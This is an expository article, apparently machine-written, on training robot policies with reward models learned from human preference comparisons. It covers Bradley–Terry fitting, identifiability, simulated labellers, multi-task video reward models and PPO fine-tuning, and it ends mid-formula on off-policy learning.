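# Training robots with rewards learned from human preferences, and how the learned reward can diverge from what users want

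## Robot policies, rewards and human preferences

Preference-based reward learning trains robots on tasks whose goals people can recognise but struggle to write down. People watch pairs of recordings of the robot and pick the better one from each pair. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that can score any recording, and then train the robot to behave in ways that score well. The same method, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped to shape today's chatbots. The score is an estimate of what people want, based on a limited number of judgements, so a robot trained to raise it may find behaviour that scores well but that the same people would reject.

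In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a single robot arm at Stanford University to set a table. The arm lays out a large plate, a small plate, a cup and cutlery, which start in different places each time. The program that decides what the arm does next is its *policy*. It takes in images from a wrist camera and an external camera, along with a line of text naming the task, and outputs speeds for the arm's joints.

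A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions in one execution of a task, from the first reach for a plate to the last fork. A *segment* is part of a trajectory. A *rollout* of a policy is a trajectory produced by running that policy, rather than by a person steering the arm. Robots usually begin with an *initial policy* that imitates demonstrations. For the table task, Torne and colleagues had 100 demonstrations of uneven quality, and a policy that only imitated them scored 0.68 out of 1 on their measure of success.

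To improve on its demonstrations, a robot needs some signal of which behaviour is better. *Reinforcement learning* takes that signal as a number, the *reward*, and adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the rewards add up to more. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it flips the heater on and off at random. After many rounds it has settled on heating the room when the room is cold. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

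$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, the factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the rollouts that the policy produces. If the designers leave something out of $r$, training puts no pressure on the policy to respect it.

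### Why "carefully" is hard to write as a formula

A thermostat's reward can be written in one line because room temperature is nearly all anyone cares about. For setting a table, the obvious reward is one point for a correct setting and zero otherwise. Torne and colleagues trained some policies on success and failure alone, and those policies put things in the right places but often dropped the plates instead of lowering them.

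An engineer could add a penalty for a plate's speed when it touches the table. But the arm might also swing a knife past a guest with its point outward, or move so cautiously that dinner goes cold. Fixing each problem requires a sensor reading to represent it and a weight to balance it against the others. "Neatly" is no easier to specify. In the Stanford task, a small plate is most formal to the left of the main plate, less formal on top of it and least formal to the right, and the cup's proper place depends on where the small plate went.

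In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) compared hand-written rules with a scoring function learned from feedback, using household chores for a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Some preferences were easy to code, such as keeping a glass of water upright, but others were hard, such as not carrying heavy things over fragile ones. The researchers scored each method by dividing the expert rating of its top-ranked trajectory by the best rating available. A planner that only avoided collisions got 0.38, the hand-written rules 0.44, and the learned function 0.85. The study tested only one attempt at hand-written rules, and better ones might have scored higher.

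*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer can write a simple reward that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often maximise it without doing what anyone wanted.

Demonstrating a task is often the best way to start teaching a robot, but people find it hard to steer an arm with many joints through a graceful motion, and some robots have bodies nothing like ours. Judging a robot's behavior is easier for people than demonstrating it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, describes a program that learned from people's ongoing feedback and became better at the task than its trainers. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons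 much more easily than consistent scores.

### The loop

With comparisons as the raw material, training runs in a cycle:

1. The robot runs its current policy and records the rollouts.
2. People watch two recordings and say which is better, or that they are equally good. Each judgement is a *preference label*.
3. Engineers fit the reward model to the labels, so that it gives higher scores to the behaviour people preferred. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one trajectory depends on the difference in reward.
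4. They train the policy to score well on the reward model, and may then return to step 1 with the improved policy.

For the table, Torne and colleagues collected labels on 325 pairs drawn from 270 rollouts. Each label included several judgments, such as how well the robot had placed each item and how formal the result looked. The trained policy scored 0.94, compared with 0.68 for imitation.

However, the cycle does not guarantee improvement. When annotators gave only one overall verdict on each of the same number of pairs, the trained policy scored 0.64, no better than imitation given the margins of error. With 1,625 overall verdicts, it reached 0.77. Torne and colleagues blame the ambiguity of asking "which is better?", which has no clear answer when one rollout is faster and the other is safer.

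Repeating the cycle can also change what people look at. In the same group's shorts-folding task, an annotator's early labels mostly reflected whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot folded reliably, the annotator focused on wrinkles and alignment.

### What users want, what they say, and what the reward model computes

The true reward, the preference labels and the reward model are easy to confuse, but Jain and colleagues use notation that separates them. The *true reward* is $s^*(x, y)$, the value that a user places on trajectory $y$ in setting $x$. The user never states this number and perhaps could not. Instead, the user points to a better trajectory $\bar{y}$, which reveals only that $s^*(x, \bar{y}) > s^*(x, y)$. These choices are the preference labels. The robot uses many of them to fit the reward model $s(x, y; w)$, where $w$ stands for the adjustable weights.

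Suppose a user wants a robot to put plates down gently and lay the table straight. She compares silent videos of its rollouts and cannot tell how hard the plates landed, so she picks the rollout with the straighter forks. The reward model then learns to reward straight forks but not gentleness, even though she answered honestly and the model fit her answers correctly.

Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty from their simulated robot tasks because people comparing clips could not have conveyed it. The standard formulas for these robots penalise large torques, meaning strong twisting forces at the joints, which people cannot see in a clip. Labels also depend on what people are told to look for. The instructions for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, told labellers to judge first by movement to the right, to use height as a tiebreaker, and to consider only events they saw in the clip.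 The labels therefore reflected how people read those instructions, regardless of what they themselves might have wanted a hopping robot to do.

In simulation, researchers can measure how much a policy suffers from being trained on a learned reward, because they know the formula for the true reward and can leave it out of training, then use it to score the finished policy. No such formula exists for what a real user wants from a household robot, so researchers can't measure the damage this way.

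### Origins

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) used this cycle in *APRIL* before it became well known. They had swarms of robots in mind, where an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate what the swarm should do, but can still tell a good run from a bad one. Their program demonstrated a new policy, the expert ranked it against the best so far, and the program updated its model of the expert's preferences before choosing the next policy to show. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small simulated problems, driving a car up a hill and planning a cancer treatment.

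Jain and colleagues applied preference learning to physical robot arms. Five people from outside the project trained Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, on grocery-checkout tasks, either by picking a better motion from a ranked list or by moving the arm by hand. They needed an average of 5.5 minutes per task. In both projects, the learned score was a weighted sum of trajectory features.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, studied how a system should choose which comparisons to ask people to make. In simulated driving, their system generated its own pairs of trajectories, choosing comparisons whose answers would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. It learned the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions. The paper appeared in July 2017, a month after DeepMind (2017) announced Christiano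 and colleagues' joint work with OpenAI.

That joint work added scale. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with neural networks and asked contractors about clips of one or two seconds. The contractors took three to five seconds to make each judgment. For the benchmark tasks, the researchers withheld the true reward from the policy and used it only to grade the result.

| Task | Human labels | Result |
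|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks, mostly locomotion | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most; matched or beat ordinary training on some |
| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright, after less than an hour of labelling |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of labelling |
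| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, with confusion when the background changed |

Labellers saw less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1%. The central result is that so little human feedback was enough to train the policy. A person cannot watch thousands of hours of practice, but a reward model fitted to a few hours of judgements can score all of it.

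The evidence is weaker than the table may suggest. Each result with human labels on the benchmark tasks comes from a single run, and the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks and all three of the novel behaviours. On the game Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. But human labels sometimes gave more useful guidance than synthetic labels computed from the true reward, as when labellers were told to prefer a four-legged robot that stood upright. The results also depended on collecting new labels throughout training.

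### To language models and back

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the 2017 announcement of this work, presented safety as the method's appeal, because people would no longer have to write goal functions, which can lead to dangerous behaviour if they are slightly wrong. The method had its largest success in language models, where people compared two pieces of writing instead of two clips of a hopping robot. Lambert recounts that researchers applied it to language models in 2019, then to summarising text and following instructions, and that OpenAI named it as part of ChatGPT's training when it announced that system.

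Research on robots continued during the language-model boom and has since borrowed from it. Torne and colleagues built their reward model for the table from Qwen, a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text. Engineers can also use ready-made reward models that score a robot's execution from camera images and an instruction. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that these models are increasingly used to fine-tune robot policies. It also documents a policy that got better at opening the requested drawer during training but also opened the wrong drawer more often.

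### What a physical robot changes

In simulation, human labelling costs more than practice. Christiano and colleagues put the computing for one Atari run at about $25, and 5,000 labels at about $36 at the US minimum wage. On a physical robot, practice is also limited, because the arm moves in real time and there may be only one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm that learns from large numbers of fresh rollouts, and Torne and colleagues consider it too wasteful of trials for real arms. *WoVR* (2026) likewise describes such training as impractical on hardware because it needs many parallel rollouts and constant resetting.

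A simulator can return plates to their starting places on command, but in a real kitchen somebody has to clear the table after every attempt. *CRONOS* (2026) identifies this need for human resets as a limit on real-world reinforcement learning. Some systems try to avoid it by choosing tasks so that each one ends where another can start. The robot in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) works this way, and its success rate over eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, though it still needed 30 rescues in a six-hour run.

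A real robot's mistakes can also cause damage, such as smashed plates in a kitchen, whereas a simulated robot can fall over harmlessly. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains policies inside a learned video simulation partly because of the safety risks of real-world exploration. Jain and colleagues had users preview each planned motion on a screen, because early proposals could be far from what users wanted. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to peel vegetables and fruit, where a failed attempt can ruin the food. They used only 50 to 200 trajectories, and one expert rated the peels instead of comparing them in pairs.

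Small numbers like these are typical, and each comparison provides little information. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from preferences alone very inefficient because the answers are binary, while the reward function is continuous and has many dimensions. The 325 pairs for the table have to cover plates, cup, cutlery, care and speed, from every starting arrangement the robot may encounter.

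People usually judge a physical robot from video. The Stanford annotators saw two recordings side by side and could not feel how firmly the gripper held a cup. The reward model received even less information, a sequence of twenty sampled moments per rollout in images 128 pixels square. At that resolution, a plate landing hard may look much the same as one landing softly.

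## Turning human comparisons into a reward model

Training a policy requires a numerical reward for every step of every rollout, but a preference label only records which of two videos someone liked better. Engineers therefore fit a reward model, a scoring rule that would explain the choices people made.

### From two clips to a trained network

Christiano and colleagues store each comparison as two segments, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and a pair of weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$. If the person prefers the first segment, $\mu(1)=1$ and $\mu(2)=0$. If she judges them equally good, both weights are one half. If she cannot compare them, the researchers discard the pair.

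The reward model $\hat r$ is a neural network that takes in the observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at one step and outputs one number. To predict a choice, the program runs the network on every step of both segments and adds up the outputs for each:

$$\hat R^{i} = \sum_{t} \hat r(o^{i}_t, a^{i}_t)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the two sums into a probability that the person prefers the first segment:

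$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R^1}}{e^{\hat R^1} + e^{\hat R^2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R^1 - \hat R^2)}}$$

Only the difference between the sums matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

Suppose the first clip shows the arm lowering a plate, the second shows it fumbling with a fork, and each lasts four steps. The network scores the first clip's steps 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 2, and the second clip's steps 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 1. The formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, that a person prefers the plate clip.

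The next step is to compare this prediction with the answer. The cross-entropy loss is large when the network gave a low probability to the choice the person actually made:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

If the annotator preferred the plate clip, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If she preferred the fork clip, it is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss. The slope of the loss is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so an answer that disagrees with the network's prediction affects the scores almost three times as strongly as one that agrees.

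Each label pushes the predicted reward equally at every step of a clip, because it doesn't record which moment made the annotator prefer one clip to the other. The network can learn which moments matter only from many labels, as some moments appear often in preferred clips and others don't. If gentle landings and straight forks always appear together in the recordings, the labels can't show which of them people liked.

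People also click the wrong button. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such errors should become rarer as the gap between clips grows, but a bored annotator can misclick on an obvious pair too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. This barely changes the prediction in the example above, from 73% to 71%. But when the sums differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower sum, the original formula gives a loss of about 10. The corrected formula caps the loss at about 3, which limits how much a single mistake can affect the network.

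A network trained on only a few hundred labels can also memorise them without learning anything general. Christiano and colleagues train several networks on different random samples of the labels and average their outputs. For each network, they hold back about 37% of the data and constrain the weights just enough to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. The early robot work needed simpler methods. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two options' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*.

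### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited, error-free human comparisons would not identify a single reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that two reward functions can produce exactly the same preferences over trajectories, in which case no amount of preference data can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy, which depends on the task.

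Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises the total for a $k$-step segment by $kc$. If both segments in a comparison have $k$ steps, the difference between their totals stays the same, and so do the predicted probability and the loss. A chatbot's reward model usually scores a whole response once, so the constant raises every response's score equally and doesn't change which response is best. A robot collects reward at every step, and its behavior may affect how many steps it takes, so the constant can change which behavior earns the most reward.

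Suppose a robot arm has to put a bowl on a table, and the episode ends when it succeeds or after 240 steps. Over the first 100 steps, the learned reward averages 0.5 per step, for a total of 50. The arm can now set the bowl down and end the episode with 50, or hold it just above the table for the other 140 steps at 0.9 per step and end with 176. Hovering therefore earns more than finishing. If we subtract 1 from the reward at every step, finishing earns more, with a total of −50 against −64 for hovering. Both versions of the reward fit comparisons between clips of equal length equally well.

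In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm on a bowl task like this one, using a reward model whose output runs from 0 to 1. According to the paper's appendix, they add −1 to that output at every step until the task succeeds, so the sum can be positive only at the moment of success. In a two-stage task, where the robot puts corn in a pot and then puts on the lid, they add −2 per step during the first stage. This makes moving on to the second stage worthwhile even if the learned reward is somewhat wrong.

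Subtracting a constant from the reward can also cause problems if an episode can end in failure. If a walking robot loses points at every time step, it gets its best score by falling over at once, which ends the episode. In the standard versions of the simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, episodes do end when the robot falls. They replaced this rule with a penalty, because ending the episode at a fall reveals information about the task that was supposed to come only from people. The change also made every episode the same length, so the constant does not affect which policy is best.

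The constant no longer cancels when two clips differ in length, but comparing such clips can measure it only if people add up reward over time, so that a longer stretch of good behaviour beats a shorter one. I doubt many annotators judge videos that way.

The scale of the reward is also uncertain, because an annotator with mild preferences who answers very consistently can produce the same labels as one with strong preferences who answers carelessly. Doubling every learned reward does not change which policy is best when that reward is used alone. But if an engineer adds another term, such as the −1 per step above, doubling the learned reward gives it more weight relative to that term.

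Engineers set the scale and zero point of the learned reward by convention. Christiano and colleagues normalize each network's rewards to zero mean and a fixed spread before averaging across networks, so that a network with large outputs doesn't dominate the average. Another common choice is to compress each output into the range −1 to 1. Both methods make the numbers manageable, but the zero point depends on the engineer's convention and the rollouts at hand, so an idle second may count as slightly good or slightly bad without anyone having asked the user which it should be.

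A subtler ambiguity is mostly harmless. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score for how promising a state looks, such as how close the gripper is to the plate, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When the discounted additions are summed along a trajectory, all the terms cancel except those for the start and the end. $\Phi$ is defined as 0 for a finished episode, so the discounted total reward shifts by the same amount for all complete runs from the same starting point, and comparing those runs can't reveal the addition. The addition also doesn't change which policy is best, a result from 1999, though it can make learning faster or slower. Short clips begin and end in different states, so labels on them do carry some information about $\Phi$.

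### Clips, ties and which pairs to show

Akrour and colleagues asked their expert to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used much shorter clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. In their experiments, the network learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames gave much worse results than comparing clips, for the same number of labels.

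Short clips can make a robot's actions hard to judge in a task like setting a table. Two clips usually start from different situations, and one that opens with the plate already in place may look good whatever the arm does next. A clip may also end before the consequences of a move appear. A label on a whole rollout covers the outcome, but it gives only one bit of information about all the steps the robot took.

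Raters should be allowed to declare a tie. A tie sets both weights to one half, so the loss is lowest when the two sums are equal, and training pulls them together. Forcing a choice would push the sums apart based on an arbitrary answer. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not too common.

Deciding which pairs to show is harder. Picking at random wastes effort on pairs whose answer the network can already predict. Christiano and colleagues draw ten times as many candidate pairs as they need, have three networks each predict the answers, and show people the pairs on which the predictions differ most. On some of their tasks, this method did worse than picking at random.

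*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark in which a program replaces the human labeller, compared several rules for choosing which pairs to label on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged walker. Choosing pairs the reward model was unsure about led to the best walking, even though those pairs produced more ties than the others. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of situations was no better than choosing at random, and slower to compute. Together with the earlier failures, this suggests that asking about uncertain pairs is a reasonable default that an engineer should check on each new task.

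Choosing which behaviors to compare can't help much if they all look alike, as they do at the start, when an untrained robot only twitches. An algorithm called PEBBLE addresses this by first letting the robot explore without a task, rewarding it only for reaching unfamiliar states, so that people see varied behavior in the first questions. The timing of questions seems to matter less. Lee, Smith and colleagues tried asking more questions early, more late, or at a constant rate, and the differences were small in most of their environments.

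### Labellers who make mistakes

Testing choices like these with people would take months, which is why most such experiments use simulated labellers. The program knows the true reward $r$ and answers from it. Earlier studies mostly used a perfect labeller, and Lee, Smith and colleagues wanted to know what happens with worse ones. Their program starts from the Bradley–Terry formula with two extra settings:

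$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^j_t, a^j_t)\big)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a segment. The parameter $\beta$ sets how consistent the labeller is. At 0 the labeller answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the answers become perfectly consistent. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 makes the end of the segment count for more than the beginning. The parameter $\epsilon$ is the probability that the labeller reverses an answer by accident.

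| Labeller | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with more true reward | $\beta \to \infty$ |
| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry odds | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Like the oracle, but reverses one answer in ten | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both segments are poor | Minimum reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the segments are close | Maximum difference |
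| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |

For the Skip and Equal labellers, the threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a segment of that length, so it rises as the robot improves. The Myopic setting favours later steps heavily, with the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carrying about two-thirds of the weight.

Lee, Smith and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, with ten runs of each. Both algorithms did fairly well with three of the labellers: Oracle, which always had to choose; Skip, which skipped poor pairs; and Equal, which declared ties. On Quadruped, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. Both algorithms often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, the two labellers that give wrong answers.

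The Stoc result is more worrying. The Stoc labeller's answers follow the same formula that the reward model assumes, so the formula is probably not the cause. The more likely cause is that noisy answers carry less information and the number of questions was fixed. For the Mistake labeller, Lee, Smith and colleagues tried a correction much like the 10% one described earlier. They trained the network to assign each label a probability of 95% instead of 100%. This made little difference in their test on a simulated walker.

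These experiments are easier for the method than a real kitchen would be. The reward models received exact simulator readings, not camera images. For the arm tasks, such as pressing a button, the labeller answered up to 20,000 questions, about sixty times the 325 pairs that people judged for the Stanford table. Each labeller also has only one flaw, and none in the table judges by the wrong thing, as an annotator might who can't tell from a silent video how hard a plate landed and goes by the forks instead.

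### Reward models for many robots and tasks

So far, each reward model has served one task, with labels collected on that task's rollouts. An engineer with a ready-made model that scores any video against an instruction could skip the labelling. The builders of these models need far more examples than they could pay people to judge, so they create most of them artificially.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, train a model to give one score from 1 to 5 at the end of an episode. A 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction has changed, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. They chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated arm tasks, in which policies trained on a learned yes-or-no judgement of success improved much more slowly than policies trained on learned progress scores. Five levels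 worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to apply consistently.

Their main source is Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Nearly all of these succeed, and a model that has only seen success has no reason to give a low score. The researchers create failures from the same videos in two ways:

- They keep the video and change the instruction. One AI model describes a clip of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, and others propose different commands, such as putting the pepper on a shelf (some progress) or cleaning the pot (none).
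- They keep the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot appears to stop partway.

An AI model then checks each example against the scoring rules and rejects those that don't fit. The rest of the training data comes from RoboArena, a project in which people choose tasks, run robot policies on them, and score how far each attempt got. In all, 45,072 examples were used to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

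When the researchers left out the manufactured failures, the smaller model's average error on a test set that people had checked rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. RoboArena's real failures were not an adequate substitute, probably because they all come from one type of robot.

Liang and colleagues train Robometer on both progress scores and comparisons, because they object to relying on scores alone. For a successful demonstration, the score can simply rise from 0 to 1 as the video runs. But if the arm almost places a cup and then knocks it over, it is hard to say how much progress it had made at each moment. It is much easier to agree that this attempt was worse than one that succeeded.

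Robometer is also built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. During training it takes in an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. After every frame of the first video it estimates how far the task has got and whether it is finished, and after the second video it predicts which robot did the task better. Its loss is a plain sum of three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}} + L_{\text{comparison}}$$

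For the progress part, the target at frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames is $t/T$. The network predicts a probability distribution over ten levels of progress, and the mean of that distribution is the reward. For the success part, the target is 0 until the task is done and 1 afterwards. Operators often leave the camera running after they finish, so the researchers watched ten recordings from each source and marked where the task ended.

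The comparison part uses cross-entropy, as before, but drops the Bradley–Terry formula. The network looks at both videos at once and outputs a probability without first scoring each video separately. Liang and colleagues tried both approaches, and the direct one ranked unseen attempts much more accurately. With the direct approach, however, the reward that later trains a robot is the progress estimate, so the comparisons influence it only indirectly, by changing the parts of the network that all three outputs share.

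The comparisons themselves come from three rules:

- An attempt that succeeded, or got further, beats one that failed at the same task.
- A video that matches the instruction beats a video of some other task, whose target progress is set to zero throughout.
- A successful video running forwards beats a copy that runs forwards and then backwards, as if the robot had undone its own work.

Both videos always have eight frames, so the network can't use length as a clue. Half of the mismatched pairs come from within a single dataset, which stops it from telling tasks apart by the look of the room. Dropping the rewound videos hurt accuracy more than dropping either of the other two rules.

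| Source of Robometer's training data | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| Mostly successful demonstrations | 846,139 |
| Collections that include failed attempts | 140,299 |
| Videos of people in kitchens | 37,030 |
| Matched recordings of people and robots | 35,902 |
| Total | 1,059,370 |

Failed attempts are scarcer than you might expect from the total, and nearly three-quarters of the collections that include them come from simulators. Adding comparisons to the progress scores improved Robometer's rankings of unseen attempts, and adding failed attempts improved them further despite these limitations.

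Most of this supervision comes from rules about success, matching instructions and the direction of time, or in RoboReward's case from other AI models, rather than from users saying which of two videos they prefer. RoboArena's scores come closest to human judgments, but they measure how much of the task the robot completed. RoboArena directly supplies 12,379 of Robometer's trajectories, a little over 1%.

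RoboReward's scale is based on the final state, so a plate dropped into the right place on the table earns a 5 unless the instruction mentions care. In Robometer's training data, demonstrations of slamming the plate down and of lowering it gently both end with a progress of 1, and none of the three rules ranks one above the other. A user who wants the plates lowered gently would still have to tell the robot, as Torne and colleagues' annotators did when they judged the Stanford arm's rollouts.

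## Using the reward model to improve a policy

A reward model can score a video of an arm setting down a plate, but the score alone doesn't reveal which joint speeds would have earned more. Engineers can't calculate this backwards from the score either, because they have no exact formula for how a real plate slides, tips and lands. Training methods have to find out which actions raise the score, either by trying them or by comparing recordings of past attempts. The choice of method affects how long the robot must practise and how much of the policy changes. (An engineer can also leave the policy alone and have a program pick the best-scoring of several proposed motions each time, but then the policy itself doesn't improve.)

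### Learning from fresh rollouts

Under PPO, the policy outputs a probability distribution, such as a bell curve around a joint speed, and draws each action from it at random, so some attempts turn out better than others. PPO collects a batch of rollouts, scores them with the reward model, and calculates an *advantage* $\hat A_t$ for each action. The advantage is the reward that followed the action minus the reward that a second network, the value network, had predicted from the state in which the action was taken. PPO then adjusts the policy to make actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative ones less likely.

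A batch of rollouts describes only the policy that produced it, so a large change based on one batch can go badly wrong. PPO limits the change using the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once the new policy makes an action with a positive advantage 20% more likely than the old policy did, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. After a few passes over the batch, the program discards it and collects another.

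Hundreds of small updates can still carry a policy far from where it started. Engineers who fine-tune language models usually add a penalty for this drift, and the same penalty works for robots. If $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, the reward at each step becomes

$$\hat r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The logarithm, averaged over the new policy's actions, is the KL divergence between the two policies. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the new policy takes some action ten times as often as the initial policy did. The penalty for that action is $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23, so the change is worthwhile only if the action's reward is high enough to offset it.

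The penalty keeps the robot near behaviour that the reward model was probably trained on. It also protects skills that the reward may not cover, such as gripping a cup without crushing it. It doesn't help a robot trained from scratch, which has no competent policy to stay close to.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles et al., 2025) trained a drone from scratch to fly powerloops, which are repeated vertical circles. Training used PPO in a simulator for 30 million steps, which would be about a week of non-stop flying at the real drone's rate of 50 commands per second.

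Their method trains five reward networks and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. If the networks' average totals for two clips are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 1 between the averages gives 92% if both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2. The drone also earns a bonus for flying in ways the networks disagree about. Before each round of refitting, the program restarts whichever network predicts the newest labels worst.

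The researchers first tested this with 1,000 synthetic labels, which a program computed from a hand-written reward. That reward paid for speed around the circle and penalised leaving its plane or sending jerky commands. They graded the finished policies on the same formula, averaging three runs:

| Training signal | Score | Spread across runs | Share of direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward, used directly | 432 | ±191 | 100% |
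| Synthetic preferences, new method | 382 | ±81 | 88.4% |
| Synthetic preferences, standard Bradley–Terry method | 239 | ±158 | 55.2% |

These percentages are rough because the runs were few and their results varied widely. The 88.4% also measures how well the method recovers a formula the researchers already had, and that formula may differ from what people like.

To test that, one person judged 1,000 pairs of simulated flights. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the hand-written reward agreed with this person, who had also written it, on only 60.7% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that the hand-written reward misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. However, it also penalises jerky commands, which a viewer may not see, and some of the disagreement could come from inconsistency in the single annotator's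 judgments.

Policies trained on the person's labels, the synthetic labels and the hand-written reward all flew powerloops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The team also used human preferences alone to teach a vertical figure-eight, for which they had written no reward.

PPO can also start from a policy that already imitates demonstrations. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Reward Models* for simulated arm tasks. Their stated objective includes PPO's clip but no KL penalty. Their reward model, another adaptation of Qwen3-VL, estimates progress from camera images in increments of a tenth. Each query takes about a third of a second, so they query it every ten steps and reuse the score in between.

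After about 768,000 steps, the success rate rose from 55.6% to 58.9%. The policy reached 60.7% when trained on the simulator's own reward, 57.4% on Robometer's, and 53.4% on RoboReward-8B's, which was worse than before training. Each result comes from one training run, and repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by one to three points, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The researchers also trained the policy on the sum of three of their own reward models, for progress, completion and frame-by-frame improvement. It reached 55.3%, lower than with any of the three alone, perhaps because the scores have no common scale.

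### Keeping old rollouts and rescoring them

PPO needs so much practice partly because it discards each batch. *Off-policy* algorithms keep every step in a replay buffer, recording the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. From these records they train a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the total reward that will follow an action. For each stored step, the training target is

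$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

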